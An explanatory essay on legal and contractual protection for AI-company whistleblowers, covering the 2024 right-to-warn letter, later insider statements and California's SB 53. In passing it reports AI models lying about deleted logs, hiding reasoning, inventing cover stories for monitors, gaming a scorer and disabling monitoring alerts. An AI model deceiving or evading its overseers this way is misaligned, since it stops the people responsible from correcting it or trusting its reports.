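OpenAI gave a weaker assurance about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This was not a binding commitment, and Vox noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from sales if they criticised it or refused to sign. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, so the 2023 agreement may no longer govern its employees' equity. The problem is smaller at a listed company such as Google, whose staff can sell their vested shares on the stock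 market.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After people began discussing them publicly in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce it. His public statement is clear, but a signed release would give an employee more certainty.

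Most of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. According to AIWI, the January 2026 edition gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 because it explicitly says that neither kind of contract can stop its staff from blowing the whistle about safety. OpenAI and Google got 7 each. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection. These scores don't show whether the contracts at the companies that scored zero forbid safety reports, or how Anthropic would treat someone who made one. Before signing, an employee at any of these companies could ask for a written exception for safety reports to government agencies and a promise that her right to sell vested shares won't depend on what she says.

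## Warning the public: the 2024 right-to-warn letter and later statements

OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in May 2024, but its staff still could not tell the public what they had seen at work. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for that freedom in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). According to AIWI, the group formed after Daniel Kokotajlo wrote publicly about refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. Insiders have since warned the public through a much larger letter, resignations and anonymous interviews. Most of these warnings concern AI in general, and very few describe what a particular model did.

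### The signatories and their four requests

Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. Seven were former employees, two of them anonymous, and four were current employees, all anonymous. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee to give his name. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Nanda wrote he had nothing to warn about at his present or former employer, but signed because he thought any company building such powerful AI had to earn the public's trust. Three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

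The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Companies would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. They would give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
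3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could take concerns about risk to the same bodies or to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories begin with risks that the companies acknowledge, from misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. The companies know a lot about these risks that outsiders don't, such as what their models can do and how well the safeguards work. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubt that specially designed company structures can change this. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share their knowledge with governments, and none with the public. The signatories conclude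 that until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

In the 2024 right-to-warn letter, current and former AI company employees argue that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which may be the one failing to act. They add that ordinary whistleblower law is insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they fear are not yet regulated.

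This claim about the law is the most important step in the argument. An engineer at a chemical plant can report a violation if her employer switches off a legally required alarm. By contrast, a researcher whose model lied about deleting log files had no obvious violation to report in 2024, even if the model was dangerous. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, made the same point in an article for CNN. A safety rule can therefore help employees even if regulators struggle to enforce it, because employees can report violations of it.

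Lawmakers could also extend whistleblower law to dangers that are legal. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* proposes that companies should not be able to stop staff from telling the government about significant risks to public welfare or broken public commitments. Jacob Hilton, who signed the right-to-warn letter, was especially worried about broken commitments. He wrote that OpenAI had published a thorough framework for testing dangerous models, but that the teams applying it might not get enough time to finish the tests, and that the public had no good way to find out.

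The letter's signatories say that the public can't rely on all AI companies to share information voluntarily, yet the remedy they propose is a set of voluntary promises. A promise about how a company treats its staff is easier to check than a promise to be open, since a dismissed employee can say publicly that the company broke it. But such a promise is much weaker than a law, and a company that expects embarrassing disclosures has the most reason to refuse to make one.

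### Objections to the letter

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error, in comments that Zvi quotes. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some form of protection, but thought the fourth commitment would let safety staff disclose company secrets whenever they judged it right. He wrote that AI companies had long allowed employees to talk publicly about the dangers of AI as long as they did not share confidential information, and that if safety researchers claimed a right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

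The letter is narrower than Achiam suggests. It asks employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, to use it before going public. According to Zvi, two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the goal was to get companies to create such a process. The freedom to go public gave companies a reason to create one. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

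Even so, Achiam had reason to worry. The letter says employees should remain free to warn the public as long as no adequate process exists, and an adequate process has to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. At a company without one, employees would have had this freedom immediately. The letter also doesn't specify who decides that a process has failed. Zvi supported the first three commitments but thought the fourth would do more harm than good. He thought it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm. Beyond that, he thought an employee who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences.

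Some confidential information is also dangerous in itself, as Achiam pointed out. The third commitment makes an exception for trade secrets and other intellectual property, but the letter has none for details that would help an attacker, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Its general rule against unnecessary disclosure covers many of these cases, since the public can usually learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. But an explicit exception would have answered the objection better, and the signatories would have given up little by including it.

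Employees can also be wrong. One critic on social media paraphrased the letter as a demand to spread secrets whenever "the vibes are off". The letter doesn't specify how confident an employee must be before going public. With the invented figures used earlier, the researcher would need to be about 67% sure to justify a public accusation, and one transcript made her only 20% sure. The best reply is that an independent organisation with the right expertise could examine the evidence first and stop many false alarms before they harmed anyone's reputation. Zvi would also hold employees responsible if they turned out to be wrong or revealed more than necessary. That might be fair for public disclosures, but it would discourage a researcher who is 20% sure from making even a confidential report, and most such reports would be worth making.

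In response, OpenAI told Axios that it had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee led by directors and senior safety staff (*OpenAI insiders' call*). It also said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In the statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four commitments. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*.

In reply to this kind of answer, Hilton said that an employee who discovers that a company has broken a safety commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself". A hotline hides the employee's name, but the company still judges the complaint. The signatories did not reject internal reporting, and their case is strongest where the company has already heard the concern and done nothing.

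### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely adopted the first commitment. Both have said they will no longer hold former staff to their standard non-disparagement terms, and OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity. Some of these assurances are informal. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, said OpenAI released her by email, although her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. In at least two of OpenAI's equity sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million, according to 2024 CNBC reporting quoted by Zvi. The lower limit applied whether or not former employees had criticised the company, but it shows how much control OpenAI had over the value of their equity. Anthropic has since gone public, so its former staff should depend less on the company's permission to sell.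 In January 2026, Meta and xAI still had no publicly disclosed protection for staff who speak out about safety.

The letter's second commitment, an anonymous process for reporting concerns, is only partly in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer anonymous channels, but reports normally go to the company's own staff or executives. The signatories wanted the same process to reach regulators and an independent organisation, and wanted employees to be able to verify its anonymity. OpenAI employees can contact a government agency, but they have to find the right official and explain the evidence without the company's help.

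On the third commitment, practice has changed more than written policy. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government agencies, which is much narrower than a general freedom to address the public. But while the four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter all did so anonymously, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed under their own names in September 2026 that AI could cause human extinction. The change is harder to judge because OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni that October, weeks after he posted a similar estimate, although the company gave a different reason.

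No frontier developer appears to have publicly made the fourth commitment. The October dismissals suggest that OpenAI, at least, still treats sharing sensitive information outside its procedures as a reason to fire someone. Achiam described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which staff may express fears about AI but not reveal the confidential evidence behind them.

### A letter that company leaders signed

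General opinions about risk should be treated separately from specific evidence about a model. Someone could believe that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone without ever having worked at an AI company. A report that a model deleted log files in a test and denied it is specific evidence, which other people can check if they learn which model and test it concerns.

Critics faulted the 2024 letter for containing no specific evidence. A contributor to *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, had expected warnings about the dangers of AI and complained that the signatories wrote about nondisclosure agreements instead. The criticism partly misses the letter's purpose, which was to obtain permission to give such warnings. Platformer made the same complaint but acknowledged that the agreements might explain the lack of detail.

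When the right-to-warn letter came out, the press also reported Kokotajlo's specific claim that Microsoft had tested Bing in India without approval. Microsoft denied this at first but later reversed its position, as Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, recalled in a letter to Sam Altman. Kokotajlo's claim was specific enough for others to investigate, and its central fact held up. It was evidence that an approval had been skipped, but not evidence about whether the model was misaligned.

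The next large letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeals to a different audience, the US government. It was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder points out that they don't ask for a pause.

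akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatures made that day, lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). About 24% of those on the first day's list were anonymous, compared with 46% in 2024. Signing was less risky than in 2024 because Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said in the same month that OpenAI might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

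A statement that an employer endorses shows outsiders how widely people in the industry share a concern, though it is hardly whistleblowing. The 70 people who added comments disagreed about how serious the concern was. One Anthropic employee wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while another called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Achiam signed, as did Nanda and Ziegler, who had taken the opposing position in 2024. Achiam hoped any new controls would not be excessive.

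The statement contains no evidence about a particular model, and the comments are mostly opinions, though a few describe work inside the companies. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen the pace put pressure on AI companies to cut corners on safety. He gave no example, but an investigator could ask him which corners and when.

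### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, also signed. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He argued that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were racing because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake.

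Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up his first shares, which would have vested after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as openly. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

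He wrote that people building AI earnestly thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they softened for the press, according to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Two colleagues supported the broader claim, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

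These estimates may have little to do with what the researchers saw inside the company. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Many of the respondents had presumably never seen an unreleased model at Anthropic or OpenAI. Hubinger's other admission is more informative, because he is well placed to know and it reflects badly on his employer. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one.

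Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried that pressure would lead teams to skip steps. He also said that models routinely noticed when they were being tested and took this into account, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This claim is relevant to misalignment, but published experiments had already shown the behavior, and he gave no details of a model or a test. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

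Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out after him that week and asked AI companies to be more open about the risks, according to Mint. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, has gathered testimonies from insiders at frominside.ai. Several such accounts are stronger evidence than one if the insiders saw the same thing independently, but they add much less if the insiders are all repeating a view common among their colleagues.

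### Anonymous claims about unreleased models

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 came closest to specific evidence about unreleased models. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release certain models. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

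Some of the sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, that is misalignment evidence of the kind the researcher found in her transcript. But the report doesn't identify the models, describe the tests or give the number of times this happened, so it is unclear whether the sources saw a stable tendency, a faulty test or a few odd transcripts. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had read the transcripts themselves, since Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates and spoke to people inside and outside the companies. The claims are plausible, partly because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its potential misbehaviour, and they give regulators a good reason to ask for the test results.

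| Public statement | Who spoke | What they did | Specific evidence about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | 13 insiders, 6 of them anonymous | Asked companies for four commitments | None; one signatory separately described an unapproved test |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 employees on the first day, 267 of them anonymous | Asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development | None |
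| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One named researcher | Resigned and urged colleagues to demand change | A general remark that models notice tests |
| Axios report, November 2026 | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Spoke to a journalist | Hidden reasoning and cover stories, with no model or test identified |

Far more detailed evidence about misaligned models became public in 2026 through OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports, the METR and Redwood investigation, and the researchers who found agents on the German wiki. Insiders' public statements added little to it. Confidentiality agreements are one reason, but Barnes described others in comments that Zvi quotes. Companies can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or can make work harder for her colleagues, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. A right to publish confidential information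 would remove only some of these pressures.

According to Mills, some of the people involved see keeping the most powerful models inside the companies as a partial solution. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers and independent researchers would also never get to use the model, so almost the only people able to notice that it was misaligned would be employees, who would still be bound by their confidentiality agreements.

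## California's SB 53 and other laws in force

Since January 2026, a California law has limited AI companies' use of confidentiality agreements to stop some employees from reporting dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also adds a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code, starting at section 1107. Under that chapter, certain employees can report a dangerous model to the authorities even if the company has broken no law. The 2024 right-to-warn letter had complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not cover such dangers.

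### Companies, employees and dangers

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

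LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The list was probably incomplete, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's briefing, said technical progress might push many more models over the threshold in the coming years.

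The chapter gives its strongest protection to covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury, or damage to or loss of property.
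2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the only one that requires no injury or loss, and it describes misalignment evidence most directly. But its two conditions exclude a lot. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, and researchers often look for deception with such tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so that exclusion might not apply to the false records they created. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic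 scorer, and it is unclear whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

SB 53 also contains a slightly narrower version of this list, which determines what companies must report. Under that version, a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The Labor Code version also includes thefts that cause only property loss, which makes it easier for security staff to argue that they are covered employees.

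A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

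The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already public in a similar form. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage it does. Except where weapons are involved, the definition therefore covers misalignment better than misuse.

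### The ban on retaliation and the internal channel

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for certain disclosures, or to have any rule or contract that prevents those disclosures. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

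A company therefore can't use a nondisclosure agreement to stop a covered employee from sending such a report to the Attorney General. The statute defines a covered employee as "an employee", so its protection for former employees is less clear.

Another part of the same section requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. This duty and the ban on retaliation apply to different companies and set different standards for the reporting employee's belief, though commentators often treat them as one rule.

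| | Ban on retaliation | Internal channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | All frontier developers | Only large ones |
| Who receives the report | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | The company |
| What the employee must believe | She has reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or violation | She believes it in good faith |
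| What the company must do | Neither silence nor punish her | Accept anonymous reports, update her every month, and inform officers and directors every quarter |

If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns, so the monthly update helps OpenAI employees whose concerns fall within the statute. It is less useful to someone who finds a problem three weeks before a launch, because the first update may come after the launch.

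An employee can use the channel properly and still lack protection. LawAI gives the example of someone who reports in good faith but can't show reasonable cause. If the company identifies and punishes her, she has no claim under the ban on retaliation. Companies will often be able to identify the reporter, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. The list of recipients may contain another gap. It includes a colleague with authority to investigate only if that colleague is also a covered employee, and a company could argue that a compliance officer with no safety duties isn't one.

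An employee can also report through the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators before the final votes, says an older rule covers the hotline. It requires officials to keep the information and the identities of the caller and her employer confidential during the initial review. LawAI criticises SB 53 itself for not requiring confidentiality when someone reports to the state, though SB 53 does exempt covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General can still pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

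Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can keep a notice posted in each workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send all covered employees a written notice once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

### Going to court over retaliation

An employee who sues must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher two weeks after her report and says that she copied documents to a personal laptop. It would have a better chance of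 winning if it had dismissed other people for the same thing than if it had only warned them.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to get her job back. She must show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, such an order stays in force if the company appeals. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

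If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay reasonable attorney's fees. What else she would receive is less certain. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the chapter doesn't spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that companies can still send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages. The chapter also lets her combine its remedies with those available under other California law, such as a common-law claim for wrongful discharge, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's difficult definitions.

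The state's penalties for retaliation are small. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. A developer that retaliates probably faces a bigger threat from the employee's own lawsuit than from the state's penalties.

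### What section 1102.5 adds

Employees outside the covered group can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee in California who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of the law. She may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to any colleague who can investigate or correct the violation. The law also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry and, according to the employee guide *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, refusal to do something illegal. An employer that retaliates may have to give the employee her job back and pay lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*.

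The section doesn't cover dangers that are legal, but SB 53 gave ordinary employees more to report by making many more failures illegal. A frontier developer now breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also follow its published framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover internal use of its models. It must normally send the Office a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months.

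Jacob Hilton worried in 2024 that OpenAI might quietly fail to carry out its own testing framework. If a large developer did that today, any of its employees could report it as a violation. But the company still writes the framework, and vague wording makes a violation much harder to prove.

California's appeals courts once disagreed about whether an employee "discloses" a violation when she reports it to someone who already knows about it. The state's Supreme Court resolved the question in 2023 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, ruling that section 1102.5 protects such a report. SB 53 uses the same verb, so a court would probably read it the same way, which matters to employees whose managers have already seen the evidence and done nothing.

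### The transcript under California law

The safety researcher who found a model lying about deleted log files is almost certainly a covered employee. Even showing the transcript to her manager could be a protected disclosure, because he has authority over her. Sending it to the Attorney General could be one too. It is harder to say what she can reasonably believe the transcript shows.

If she reports a danger, she needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to think the model is probably misaligned, so her 20% estimate might be compatible with that standard. But she also has to connect a lie about log files to a disaster. If she thinks a misaligned model of this kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster large enough to be covered by the statute, her overall estimate is 1 in 5,000. The statute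 doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so a judge could decide either way. Her case would be stronger if the model had also tried to copy itself or get into systems it wasn't allowed to use.

An employee who finds a transcript suggesting that a model deceived someone in testing may do better to report a violation. If the company has published a claim that the model never did this, and she knows that the people who wrote the claim had seen the transcript, she has good reason to think the claim is misleading. She would also have good reason to think there was a violation if the company's framework required a safety committee to review any sign of deception and nobody had sent the committee the transcript.

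The 15-day rule could help her too. If the transcript shows a critical safety incident and the company discovered the incident 21 days before launch, its report is due six days before launch. But the deception clause wouldn't apply if the test was designed to elicit lying. And one transcript that may be an artefact probably doesn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A product engineer who sees the same behaviour while using the model to write code is in a weaker position, because she probably isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. If she tells the Attorney General only that the model seems dangerous, neither section clearly protects her. Section 1102.5 does protect her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company lied about the model or failed to report an incident. The result could also change if her job included checking AI agents' work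 and flagging misbehaviour, since she could then argue that she helps to manage the risk. LawAI thinks a broad reading of the definition could cover a substantial share of a company's staff, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

A contractor who found the transcript would probably have no protection under either section. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers certain contractors (*SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*), and LawAI suggests that this argument would suit those who work full-time for one company on long contracts. It would be unlikely to help a specialist who spends two weeks trying to break a model's safeguards. She can still report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public, but the Office only has to review reports from developers, so it may ignore hers. The AI company could also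 end her contract or enforce a nondisclosure agreement against her.

The researcher loses the protection of both sections if she gives the transcript to a journalist, because neither includes the press among the permitted recipients. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Reporting to the Attorney General first wouldn't make a later leak safe. The company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the leak even without the report, but a clear confidentiality rule would make that fairly easy. She could still try a common-law claim, but the result would be uncertain. Giving the transcript to a member of Congress might not be protected either, since LawAI and Luskin both question whether "federal authority" includes one.

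### Criticisms and replies

Many of the criticisms concern changes that legislators made in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, limited several kinds of incident to cases that cause harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to explain the amendments, but he said he couldn't recall the details. His office declined to name the organisations and people involved.

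Critics consider the threshold for harm far too high. LawAI says the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, and that a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count either. Luskin objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people for decades. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

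Rosenberg's objection overstates what an employee has to prove, which is that she had reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI calls that standard generally friendly to whistleblowers. The Public Press makes a related mistake in its comparison of laws, which lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs. Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but they determine which employees the chapter covers. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, as Wiener told the newspaper.

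Even so, an employee can't easily tell in advance whether her evidence is enough. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made a similar complaint in a joint letter that the committee quotes. They called the danger test inherently subjective and pointed out that researchers often disagree about what is risky. They wanted a clear line and thought that existing law, which protects reports of illegal acts, already provided one. Relying on existing law would be clearer for everyone, but it would not protect an employee who reported a dangerous model at a company that had broken no rule.

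Wiener described protection for reports of dangers that break no law as a bold new step, and the first that he was aware of. The Public Press found that aviation, car and railway laws had protected such reports for years, including those from contractors. Legislators therefore had models for a broader law, already in force in industries with serious safety risks.

Supporters defend the exclusion of contractors mainly by citing secrecy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He also said his group took seriously the companies' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. The trade secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects only reports made to government or within the company. The concern about unfair reports is more reasonable, but legislators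 could have let contractors report under the same reasonable cause standard as employees.

Ganz and Koch think the omission of outside evaluators is especially serious. These organisations test models without the career pressures that employees face, yet a company can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them from taking a concern to a regulator or even to its own board.

According to LawAI, one advantage of limiting danger reports to covered employees is that employees responsible for handling serious incidents are likely to make better-informed reports. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the security responders and on-call staff who saw early signs at OpenAI would be covered employees under a broad reading of the definition. But a product engineer may have the best evidence in the company, and the law protects her less than it protects a safety researcher who has only heard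 about that evidence.

The different standards of belief are also defensible. A company should want to hear about a weak suspicion early, so good faith is a sensible standard for its internal channel. A stricter standard for lawsuits discourages baseless claims. But legislators could have protected internal reports made in good faith while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to the government.

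It is also uncertain what officials would do with a report. LawAI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier company employees by AIWI, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, but Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded. They also reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, and they hope the law will force California to build the expertise it lacks.

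### Enforcement in 2026

California's most visible action against a frontier developer relies on laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

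The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's claims rest on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention SB 53 or a report from an employee. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

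Bonta's complaint also cites what OpenAI publicly disclosed in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI and their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, this was a critical safety incident, which OpenAI had to report within 15 days. Such incident reports are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI made one.

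Employees' reports are confidential too, and the Attorney General may have received some that nobody else knows about. From 1 January 2027, he must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports his office has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. If only a few people have reported, he may be able to publish little more than the number.

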